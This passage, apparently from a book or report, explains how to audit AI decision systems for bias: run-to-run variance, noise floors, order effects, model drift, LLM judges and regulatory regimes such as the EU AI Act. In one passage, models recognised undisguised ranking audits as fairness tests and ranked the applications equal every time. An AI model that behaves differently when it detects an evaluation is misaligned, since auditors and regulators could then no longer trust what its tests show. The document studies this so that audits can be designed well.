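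In one study that Cooper and colleagues cite, researchers repeatedly trained a network with the same data and the same seed, and measures of fairness still varied by up to 12.6 per cent. Some of the models met a legal standard of fairness that others failed. Courts are also inconsistent, but the law treats inconsistency as a fault, and judges have to give reasons that a higher court can review. Machine learning, however, needs randomness to work, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that its code is "lawless".

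Their argument concerns training, and they treat a finished model as deterministic. A lender can address it by freezing one model, as described earlier. Freezing is less effective for a generative model, because its output still varies after training ends.

But a rule can be lawful even if its results are random. The American visa lottery leaves each result to chance under a rule that the government can state, apply equally and prove it followed. What people need to know in advance is the probability. Cooper and colleagues themselves urge lawyers to think about distributions of outcomes and engineers to narrow them. A lender could turn that advice into a specification:

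1. An applicant who meets every written criterion has a probability of approval of at least 0.99, and one who fails a stated criterion has at most 0.01.
2. Everyone else goes to a loan officer, who may see the model's probability.
3. Rewording an application without changing its facts moves the probability by no more than 0.02.
4. The model, prompt, number format, software and chips stay fixed, and the seed comes from a source that the lender doesn't control.

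A regulator can test these promises before any real applicant is affected. For the first promise, 299 approvals in 299 runs of one suitable application would be enough at the 95 per cent confidence level. The third promise is harder to test if the regulator sees only decisions. Near p = 0.5, detecting a shift of 0.02 with the error rates used earlier for hiring audits would take about 9,800 runs of each wording. If the model answers with one letter, the regulator can read the probabilities directly instead of repeating the runs.

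The fourth promise covers variation whose probabilities are unknown. If the scores depend on how busy a server is, p(x) may differ between a quiet night and a busy afternoon, and an estimate from one may not hold for the other. Deterministic kernels and fixed numerical settings remove that dependence, leaving only the random draw, whose probabilities the lender knows.

A lender has less reason to decide at random than a visa lottery, which uses chance to share out scarce places among people with equal claims. If the lender can read p(x) directly, it can compare it with a threshold instead of making a random draw. If it keeps the draw, the specification allows it to refuse one in a hundred applicants who meet every criterion. Telling such an applicant that her refusal was within the permitted rate doesn't help her, so the lender should also promise that a person will decide her case again.

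## Auditing the outputs of generative decision systems

An auditor can take a frozen scorecard's decision on each applicant from the lender's records, because running the scorecard again would give the same answer. If a language model approves an applicant with some probability, the records contain only one of the answers she could have received. To learn how the system treats people, the auditor has to estimate these probabilities, or their average over many applicants. The estimate depends partly on which applicants are in the sample and partly on which answers the model happened to give them.

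### Variation between cases and between runs

Suppose an auditor draws n applications at random, runs each one k times and calculates the share approved. The variance of this estimate is

(B + W/k)/n.

B is the variance of p(x) between cases. It is large if the model nearly always approves some applicants and nearly always refuses others. W is the variance between runs of the same case, p(x)(1 − p(x)), averaged over all cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls B the data variance and W the prediction variance.

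For example, B = 0.15 and W = 0.10 fit a model that approves half of all applicants and, when run twice on the same application, gives different answers 20 per cent of the time. The standard error, the square root of the estimate's variance, is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true approval rate.

| Applications | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
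| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0158 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.0126 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.0123 |
| 1,563 | 1 | 1,563 | 0.0126 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0050 |

Running every application ten times instead of once takes ten times as much computation but reduces the standard error by only a fifth. The auditor could have achieved the same reduction by adding 563 new applications and running each application once. Reruns can't replace new applications, because they provide no information about applicants outside the sample.

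*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. An auditor who ran the same 1,000 applications ten times and treated the results as 10,000 independent decisions would report a standard error of 0.0050, less than half the true figure.

Reruns are more useful when the auditor compares two versions of the same application, for instance under two names. The applicant's general strength then cancels out, and the only remaining variation between cases is in the effect of the name. If the name has the same effect on everyone and W is 0.10 for both versions, running each version ten times instead of once reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.0141 to 0.0045. With only a few applications, though, the auditor cannot tell whether the name would matter more for other applicants.

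### The noise floor

Audits that change a person's race or sex often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes too. Some of those decisions would have changed even if the same case had been run again unaltered. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving a medical language-model agent the same 16 invented cases ten times each. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7 per cent of the time on average. This noise floor was 2.2 per cent for decisions to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the agent had no stated criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent.

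It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. The formula shows why this is wrong. If changing the group changes the probability of approval by δ, then for any one case

expected flip rate = average of the two groups' noise floors + δ².

Suppose a model approves an application with probability 0.5 under one name and 0.6 under another. The floors, which are how often two independent runs under the same name would disagree, are 50 and 48 per cent. The expected flip rate between the two names is 50 per cent, just one percentage point above the average of the floors, so it barely reflects the ten-point difference in treatment.

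The auditor can recover the name's effect by counting how many flips favour each name. In 1,000 pairs of this kind, about 300 applications would succeed only under the second name and 200 only under the first. If the name made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 audits. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend such a signed test, which is valid even with a single run of each version. The test can still miss a model that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others.

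Measuring the floor for only one group can mislead the auditor. If the two groups' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the first group's floor is 48 per cent, but the expected flip rate between the groups is 44 per cent. The auditor would see a flip rate below the floor despite a 20-point gap between the groups.

A noise floor also applies only to the settings used to measure it. Taking the majority answer from five runs reduced the agent's noise floor by 39 per cent. At temperature zero, three of four models run on the researchers' own machines gave the same answer every time, while a hosted model's answers still varied. A noise floor of zero does not indicate quality, since a model can be consistently wrong.

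### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used noise floors to test language models for a well-documented human bias. In the United States, patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than white patients. The researchers gave the models descriptions of patients in pain and asked for a severity rating from 0 to 10 and a decision about opioids. They varied the patient's race and sex, stated directly or suggested by a name, and compared each version with one describing a white man with the same condition.

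Where the software allowed it, they also used the same random seed for both patients, which can remove much of the noise from the comparison. In one model, Gemma 3, stating a different race or sex changed the decision on strong opioids in 5.7 per cent of pairs with the same seed. Two runs of an identical prompt with different seeds disagreed 17.9 per cent of the time, but this figure is not directly comparable with the first, which came from shared seeds. When both the patient's identity and the seed differed, the decision differed in 19.3 per cent of pairs, close to the rate for identical prompts.

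Shared seeds also let a study detect smaller effects. The minimum detectable difference, at 80 per cent power, is

2.80 × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, n is the number of pairs, and 2.80 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier for hiring audits. With 30 pairs, Gemma 3's minimum was 12 percentage points. The flip rate for different seeds implies a minimum of about 22 points without the shared seeds. Pairing did not help every model, however. In about half of the configurations that accepted a seed, including all those with extended reasoning, it made little or no difference.

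The 30 pairs came from only six patients, each run five times. A test that treats the patient as the unit can reverse the signs of six differences in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven identities to compare, the usual correction requires a p-value below about 0.007, which this test could not reach however many times the researchers reran the six cases.

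The extended test added 50 cases written by a clinician and covered 24 configurations of 17 models, producing 58,080 responses. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient identities remained significant after correction across the whole study. All the differences in severity ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point, and on the clinician's cases all but one were within a quarter of a point. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients.

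The evidence on opioids is weaker. Results from the six original cases could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, and a few comparisons on the clinician's cases could not rule out gaps of 10 points. On the clinician's cases, the models recommended the higher opioid dose for the white male patient in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. Gemma 3 recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than on the researchers' own computer. The model weights were the same, but the prompt format and software differed. A hospital therefore can't rely on an audit of the same model in somebody else's system.

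Young and Matthews cite the rerun rates from *Instability Floors* as the benchmark for studies like theirs. They also mention their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of decisions in five commercial models. Since noise floors can exceed 20 per cent, the lower figures might be mostly noise.

### How the audit asks

The way an audit presents its cases can hide a bias. In the pain study's pilot, the cases included the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10", and the models repeated that number in 61 to 100 per cent of responses. This left little room for any bias in judging pain to appear, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

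Using a single name to represent a group can also create a false finding. Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for patients with names from other groups than for patients with white men's names. Almost all of the difference came from comparisons with one white man's name, Greg Baker. When the comparison was with the other, Todd Walsh, the average difference was only 0.01 points. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against white men.

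In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question could explain why audits disagree. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 prompts, mostly about hiring, lending and medical triage, to five models. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. The applicants' names signalled their race and sex.

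The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four demographic groups, three fields and three question formats, was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Black job applicants received slightly higher ratings than white applicants, by 0.047 points, about half the advantage in the aid study, but that gap was too uncertain to remain significant after the correction.

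The ranking test also shows how an audit can fail when its purpose is obvious. When the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore relied on a disguised version in which the applications also differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

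Even the models' answers about the purpose of the request depended on how the question was worded. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the options, the models chose it for 70 per cent of the disguised comparisons and for 74 per cent of similar ones with no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2 per cent of the disguised comparisons that way.

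In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The data are too uncertain to show that order matters more than demographics, but its estimated effect was at least as large.

Order effects can be much larger in other systems. For *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde collected 1,638,000 decisions from 12 models, including Jev and other decision models that return probabilities. Swapping the first two of three possible answers changed between 0.0 and 72.6 per cent of choices. The swap changed less than 10 per cent of choices in most models designed to score the options, but sometimes far more in ordinary language models told to reply with a letter.

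In an extreme case on another test, the probability of choosing the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 when it appeared in one position and 0.005 when it appeared in the other. The average, about 0.50, would look like neutrality. An auditor should therefore run both orders and report the results separately. If the organisation always lists candidates in the same order, perhaps by date of application, the auditor also has to test that order, because the advantage of being first is then part of the system's behaviour in use.

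The auditor's own mistakes can produce a disparity too. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for part of the hiring test, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But in that part, the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Comparing the same applications under both wordings reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

### Planting a disparity to test the audit

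An audit may find no disparities because the system is fair or because the audit cannot detect them. To tell which, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them.

| Planted disparity, in rank positions | Recovered | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
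| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably finds a disparity of a quarter of a position or more, so the null result is good evidence against effects that large. But the largest ranking penalty in the aid study was 0.067 positions, and the two smallest planted disparities show that the analysis could easily miss an effect that small.

The researchers therefore collected another 12,000 ranked job applications, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions, below the published 0.067. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty as large as the published one remains possible there.

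A planted disparity tests the statistics, but not whether the models associate the names with race. If they don't, the audit will find no racial bias even if the models would discriminate against someone whose race was stated or obvious from dialect. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between runs, which occurred in two of the services even at temperature zero.

### Audits that expire

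Even a careful audit describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini measured how quickly that description goes out of date. Models from five companies read start-up pitches and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini varied the founder's name and university and kept the rest of the pitch the same. She ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

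Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same identifier and by the same route. With the same prompts, the extra investment it gave founders from elite universities fell from about 17,000 euros to 13,000, or from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Its 0.30 standard deviation advantage for French names over white American ones vanished. In a third run five weeks later, the extra investment for founders from elite universities was 0.38 standard deviations, so the change over the year was much larger than the short-term variation.

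The strength of this evidence depends on whether the 5,400 calls per round are treated as independent. If they are, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant. But the calls used only 36 founder names, and once the analysis allows for this, no individual change remains significant after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine measured effects, which also allows for the repeated names, still shows that the overall pattern changed (p = 0.005). The test cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced the model.

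The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across all five companies, but its size and form varied. DeepSeek's newer model shows how misleading an old audit can be:

| Advantage for founders from elite universities | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share funded | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Amount, among founders who were funded | €30,435 | €9,403 |
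| Average amount, counting refusals as zero | €31,421 | €75,055 |

An auditor who continued to compare only the amounts paid to funded founders would have concluded that the preference had shrunk by two-thirds. Overall, it had more than doubled. (A preference for elite graduates isn't necessarily unfair. Facchini chose it because it was large and common enough to track.)

Customers may get little warning of a change. The notice promised in the companies' documents ranges from none to six months, and no contract guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

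| Company | Promised notice for standard models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Gave three months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | The tested model was still in service |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | Documented only the removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
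| Google | None stated | Redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Google redirected the old name to a different model, so a customer who did not read the company's list of changes could have kept using that name without knowing the model had changed.

Monitoring by outsiders suggests that such changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services, over more than four months, for shifts in the probability of a single token. The checks revealed 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

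*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers to detect changes, since even a slight change in the model tends to make one answer dominant. It found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

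These findings weaken the case for annual audits of rented models. An employer in New York City can rely on an audit for a year, but the provider may replace the model within weeks. The old audit may still indicate which groups the new model is likely to favour, but it cannot establish that an impact ratio acceptable in January is still acceptable in October.

Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact model version in every response, and that a new audit be triggered by a change of model rather than a scheduled date. Facchini also recommends auditing whole classes of models, which would help with biases that most of them share. A lender would still need to measure the size of the bias in its own system.

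The lender can watch for unannounced changes by running the same set of test applications every month, which removes most of the variation between cases. With 1,000 applications, each run once a month, and W = 0.10, it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about four percentage points in the approval rate if the change affected everyone similarly. With a new random sample each month and B = 0.15, the change would have to be more than six points for the same chance of detection. The test set should include enough people from each group to reveal changes that affect only some groups, because the total approval rate can stay the same while one group gains and another loses.

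### Free text and who codes it

In the pain study, each model had to give a one-sentence reason, but these reasons were not analysed. Ratings and fixed categories are easy to count, but Young and Matthews acknowledge that short, structured answers may suppress a bias that would appear in free text. Many systems write letters to applicants, summaries of interviews or notes about patients. Before an auditor can compare groups, somebody has to turn these texts into data, for example by recording whether each letter encourages the applicant to try again.

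A program can extract the decision when the text contains an exact phrase or number, but the auditor still has to check the responses it fails to parse. In the investment study, 251 responses did not follow the required format. One model's failures were concentrated among certain kinds of founder, including those with minority names, so discarding them would have distorted the comparison. Facchini instead recovered all 251 with a fixed rule. The effect on the results was tiny here, but it could be serious in a system with more failures.

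Human coders can judge tone and meaning, but they are slow and do not always agree. Auditors of large systems therefore often use a second language model, called a judge. This adds another source of variation. If an auditor uses k outputs for each case and has the judge read each output m times, the variance of the estimated average becomes

(B + W/k + J/(km))/n,

where J is the judge's variance when it rereads the same text. Reading a text repeatedly reduces only the last term, so it usually improves the average less than adding cases does. It is worth more when the auditor has to decide about one particular letter.

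Judges can be very consistent and still give unreliable reasons, as Shergadwala found in *The Stability Trap*. Four models each judged 320 personnel documents 90 times. Their verdicts hardly ever changed, so Shergadwala also measured the stability of their reasons, by grouping those with the same content and calculating the share in the largest group:

| What the judge had to check | Share of reasons in the largest group |
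|---|---|
| Word count in a performance review | 19% |
| Word count in a career statement | 30% |
| Subjective qualities, such as tone | 35% to 83% |
| Whether the text contained enough examples or skills from a list | 92% to 96% |

The judge nearly always reached the same verdict on whether the document was short enough, but on average its most common word count appeared in only about 17 of the 90 runs. An auditor who checked only the verdicts would trust the judge, while anyone who challenged a verdict and asked for the word count could get a different number each time.

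Verdicts are less stable when the judge compares two answers of similar quality. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times at temperature zero on tests that compare language models. On one test, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2 per cent of verdicts changed on an identical rerun, but it deliberately compared two almost equally good models. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

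Replacing the judge matters more. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, it moved the overall score by up to four points. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated verdicts from the same judge agreed 86 per cent of the time at temperature 1, while verdicts from different judges agreed 76 per cent of the time. Ayyagari checked 15 expected rankings between models. The main judge confirmed 12 of them in every run, but only 8 held for every judge that tested them. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge. Rerunning a single judge would give the auditor a precise estimate of that judge's verdict, which may be wrong.

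A judge's errors can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose 30 per cent of the letters to group 1 and 20 per cent of those to group 2 are discouraging. If the judge misclassifies one in ten letters of each kind in both groups, it will flag 34 and 26 per cent as discouraging, and the gap will shrink from ten points to eight. If it instead wrongly flags 15 per cent of the acceptable letters to group 2, perhaps because the names in them affect its classifications, it will flag 30 per cent of that group's letters and the gap will fall to four points. More runs would not correct this. The auditor can remove names before the judge reads the letters and have people check a random sample from each group.

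The judge can change without notice as well. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendation software, records the judge's identity, its average scores and how often it raises an alert, and compares every run with earlier ones. An auditor can do something similar by giving the judge the same set of human-coded letters at each audit. If its verdicts on those letters change, a difference between this year's results and last year's may come from the judge instead of the lender's model.

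## Combining advance rules with later checks

An auditor who finds that a lender's model has begun refusing one group far more often can only report it. Whether the lender had a reason to prevent the problem depends on what the regulator required beforehand and can do afterwards. Economists studied the choice between advance requirements and later enforcement long before lenders used machine learning.

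### When to act before harm and when after

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety regulation, which sets requirements before any harm occurs, with liability lawsuits, which make firms pay afterwards. Liability works better when firms know more than regulators about their own risks. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better when firms could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

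In automated lending, the lender knows its model far better than any regulator does, which favors liability, but a refused applicant seldom learns that a faulty rule caused the refusal, which favors regulation. If a fault costs 1,000 people 300 dollars each, and one in ten finds out and recovers the money, the lender pays 30,000 dollars for 300,000 dollars of harm. Repairing the fault for 100,000 dollars would benefit society, but the lender would save money by leaving it alone. In a second paper from 1984, Shavell showed that it is often best to use regulation and liability together, and that the regulation can then be less strict than if it were used alone.

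Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules, which settle in advance what the law requires ("no more than 55 miles an hour"), from standards, which leave the details to a judge ("no faster than is reasonable"). Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. If a rule costs 500,000 dollars to draft and 100 dollars to apply to each case, while a standard costs 50,000 to draft and 5,000 to apply, the rule is cheaper overall from the 92nd case onwards. Automated systems make thousands of similar decisions, which favours rules, but a rule about a new technology may be out of date before regulators have applied it 92 times.

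Deciding details in advance is different from intervening in advance. The four-fifths threshold is fixed in advance, but regulators apply it to results. Courts apply the "business justification" standard to a tool's design, but only after the results look wrong.

### Three lending policies

Gillis and colleagues build on this work with a model of a lender and a regulator, which includes the stage between training and deployment. The lender chooses among a risky policy that lends to many people, a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers, and an imprecise one that adds pointless errors. The payoffs depend on whether the economy turns out good or bad. The regulator's utility measures how much it values the result, based on both access to credit and harm to borrowers who cannot repay.

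| Policy | Lender's profit (good / bad economy) | Regulator's utility (good / bad economy) | Visible result (good / bad economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | Great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | Good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Bad / bad |

The training data partly predict the economy. A quarter of the time, they show that a bad economy is certain. The rest of the time they are favourable, and the economy turns out good with probability 2/3. The lender earns more from the risky policy in either case.

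The regulator prefers the risky policy only when the data are favourable. In that case, the risky policy has an expected utility of (2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × (−1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative policy. After a warning, the risky policy gives −1 and the conservative one still gives 2. The regulator's highest achievable expected utility is therefore (3/4) × 3 + (1/4) × 2 = 2.75.

With no rule, the lender always chooses the risky policy. The economy is good half the time, so the regulator's average utility is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the regulator bans the risky policy in advance, the lender always chooses the conservative policy and the regulator's utility is again 2.

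The regulator could instead punish bad results, for example by shutting the lender out of future business. Gillis and colleagues represent this by replacing the lender's profit with −6. With favourable data, the risky policy now earns the lender (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × (−6) = 2 on average, while the conservative one earns (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 1 = 3. The lender therefore chooses the conservative policy even when the regulator would prefer the risky one, and the utility is again 2.

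An audit before deployment does better. The regulator inspects the policy and the training data, and allows the risky policy only if the data are favourable. Its utility is 2.75 − c, where c is the utility lost by inspecting.

The regulator can also wait and audit only if the risky policy was in use when the economy turned bad. It then punishes the lender only if the training data had contained a warning. A lender that sees a warning chooses the conservative policy, because ignoring the warning would certainly lead to an audit and a profit of −6. Bad results therefore occur only after favourable data, with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the regulator's utility is 2.75 − c/4.

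| Regime | What the lender does | Regulator's utility | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Advance ban on the risky policy | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Profit replaced with −6 after a bad result | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before deployment | Risky unless the data contain a warning | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Audit triggered by a bad result | Risky unless the data contain a warning | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

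The audit before deployment is better than no rule if c is below 0.75. The triggered audit is worthwhile for any c below 3.

### The size of the penalty

The outcome penalty does badly in this comparison because −6 is too severe. If P is the lender's profit after a penalty, a lender with favourable data earns 4 + P/3 on average from the risky policy and 3 from the conservative one. It will choose the risky policy, as the regulator wants, if P is above −3. After a warning, the lender earns P for certain from the risky policy and 1 from the conservative one, so it will choose the conservative policy if P is below 1.

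Any P between −3 and 1 therefore gives the regulator 2.75 without an audit. At P = 0, which amounts to confiscating the profit, punishing results is better for the regulator than either kind of audit, assuming it can observe results for free. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty would work in their example. The lender would earn 3.25 on average instead of 3.75, because it would lose a profit of 2 in the quarter of cases where it relied on favourable data and had bad luck.

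With a triggered audit, the regulator does not have to get the penalty exactly right. Any P below 1 works, however severe, because a lender that follows its data never incurs the penalty. A regulator that doesn't know a lender's profits can therefore threaten a heavy penalty without deterring the lender from making good loans.

In theory, a regulator that could impose any penalty would never need an audit. It could charge the lender the difference between the lender's profit and the regulator's utility. For the risky policy, the lender would pay 1 in a good economy and 3 in a bad one. For the conservative policy, it would pay 2 in a good economy and receive 1 in a bad one. The lender's remaining profit would always equal the regulator's utility, so the lender would choose the policy the regulator wanted. But the regulator would have to quantify the harm to borrowers and be able to collect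 the money.

Gillis and colleagues' main objection to outcome penalties is limited liability. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the regulator may be unable to make the penalty large enough. A slight change to the example shows this. Suppose a warning leaves a 40 per cent chance of a good economy, and the regulator can at most take the whole profit (P = 0). The regulator still prefers the conservative policy after a warning, because the risky one gives it only 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4. But the lender expects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the risky policy and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 from the conservative one, so it chooses the risky one.

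The triggered audit fails here as well. It would expose the lender after a bad result, but the lender would still lose only the profit. An audit before deployment works because the regulator can refuse to allow the risky policy. Gillis and colleagues therefore recommend checking before deployment when little punishment is possible afterwards. The benefit is small in this variant, though. With no rule, the regulator's utility is 2.6, so the audit is worth its cost only if c is below 0.15.

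### Who gets audited

If the triggered audit works as intended, it deters wrongdoing, so every lender that the regulator investigates is innocent. The regulator still has to carry out these audits, even though skipping them would save money, because a lender that expected it to skip them would start ignoring warnings again. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its policy in advance, and they leave weaker commitment for later research.

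They also leave random audits for later, but the original example shows how much these could save. If the regulator audits a share a of bad results and the penalty is −6, a lender that ignores a warning expects 2(1 − a) − 6a = 2 − 8a, which is less than the 1 it would earn from the conservative policy if a is above 1/8. The regulator therefore needs to audit only slightly more than one bad result in eight, at an average cost of about c/32. With the milder penalty of P = 0, it has to audit more than half of them.

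A trigger works only if bad results reach the regulator. New York City's enforcement of its hiring law relied mostly on complaints, many of which never reached the regulator. In lending, defaults can take two years to appear. A trigger will also produce false alarms, especially for small organisations, as the four-fifths rule does. A false alarm matters less if it leads to an audit rather than directly to a fine, but each one still costs the regulator c and takes the organisation's time.

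### Models that nobody can describe or that keep changing

These audits work only if the regulator can tell the risky policy from the conservative one. If the lender uses a deep network, the regulator may see only a rough description that sorts the three policies into two groups. A description based on overall similarity might group the risky and conservative policies together and leave the imprecise one by itself, which would be useless because nobody wants the imprecise policy. A description that separates the risky policy from the other two would be enough. Targeted explanations of credit models work because they, too, describe the part of the model on which the lender and the regulator disagree.

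Gillis and colleagues also suggest stress tests, in which the regulator runs the model on chosen applicants or in an imagined recession. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model's weights. It can work for a language model too, but the regulator may have to run each application many times.

Audits before deployment become expensive when a model changes often. If the regulator has to audit four versions of a rented model in the period covered by the payoffs, the audits cost 4c and are worthwhile only if c is below about 0.19. A triggered audit avoids most of this cost, but the auditor needs the version that made the disputed decisions, which the provider may have withdrawn.

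The regulator could instead inspect the procedure that turns training data into a policy. Gillis and colleagues mention this as a variant of their approach, and predetermined change plans apply a similar idea to updates. A lender that rents a language model usually cannot let the regulator inspect this procedure, because it did not train the model and may not know how the provider trained it.

Regulators can still use bans and outcome rules when nobody can describe the model. Gillis and colleagues consider advance bans most useful when later checks would be very expensive, or when the regulator mainly objects to particular inputs. Under outcome rules, penalties are again difficult to set. The randomness in a language model's answers adds little to that difficulty for a large lender, because independent random draws mostly average out over thousands of decisions, unlike the effects of a recession.

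### The EU's AI Act

Gillis and colleagues compare the choice between early and late checks with American car safety. Regulators supervise the development of a new model before production, and later order recalls if cars on the road prove dangerous. The EU's AI Act applies a similar scheme to software that scores borrowers or sorts CVs. Under Article 43, the supplier must complete the conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The supplier must then monitor the system in use under Article 72 of the final act, though Gillis and colleagues cite Article 79 for this duty.

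Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 73, it must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Under Article 79, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether it complies with the act. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the supplier to correct it or withdraw it from the market. Larger suppliers that break their obligations face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

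This is close to a triggered audit, since a bad result leads to an investigation and the penalty depends on whether the supplier broke the rules. The authority also has some protection against high costs, because it normally starts with documents and tests and can demand the source code only if these are not enough.

In the model, though, the regulator sees every bad result, while a European authority depends heavily on reports from the supplier. The supplier may depend on the lender or employer, which has the data on what happened to applicants. The records may also be incomplete, because suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years but the general minimum for the system's automatic logs is six months. An investigator who looks into an employer's hiring after a year might find a full description of the software but no log of the disputed decisions.

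The check before deployment has a different weakness, because suppliers of credit scoring and recruitment systems can carry it out themselves. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) gives the auditor's independence as one of the main reasons to expect audits to work. He also warns that audits without established best practices may create a false sense of security. Self-assessments are particularly likely to do this, although the threat of a later investigation gives suppliers some reason to be honest.

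None of these duties yet applies to credit scoring or recruitment software. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament adopted its position on the amendments on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

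The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. If a supplier follows an official standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

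Technical standards matter because much of the act consists of what Kaplow calls standards, which are open-ended requirements such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A technical standard could bring such a requirement closer to what Kaplow calls a rule by specifying measures and tests. Without one, each supplier has to decide what is appropriate and hope that an authority will agree later.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. She considers the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. The preamble to the amendments supports part of this criticism, describing the burden on companies as heavier than expected.

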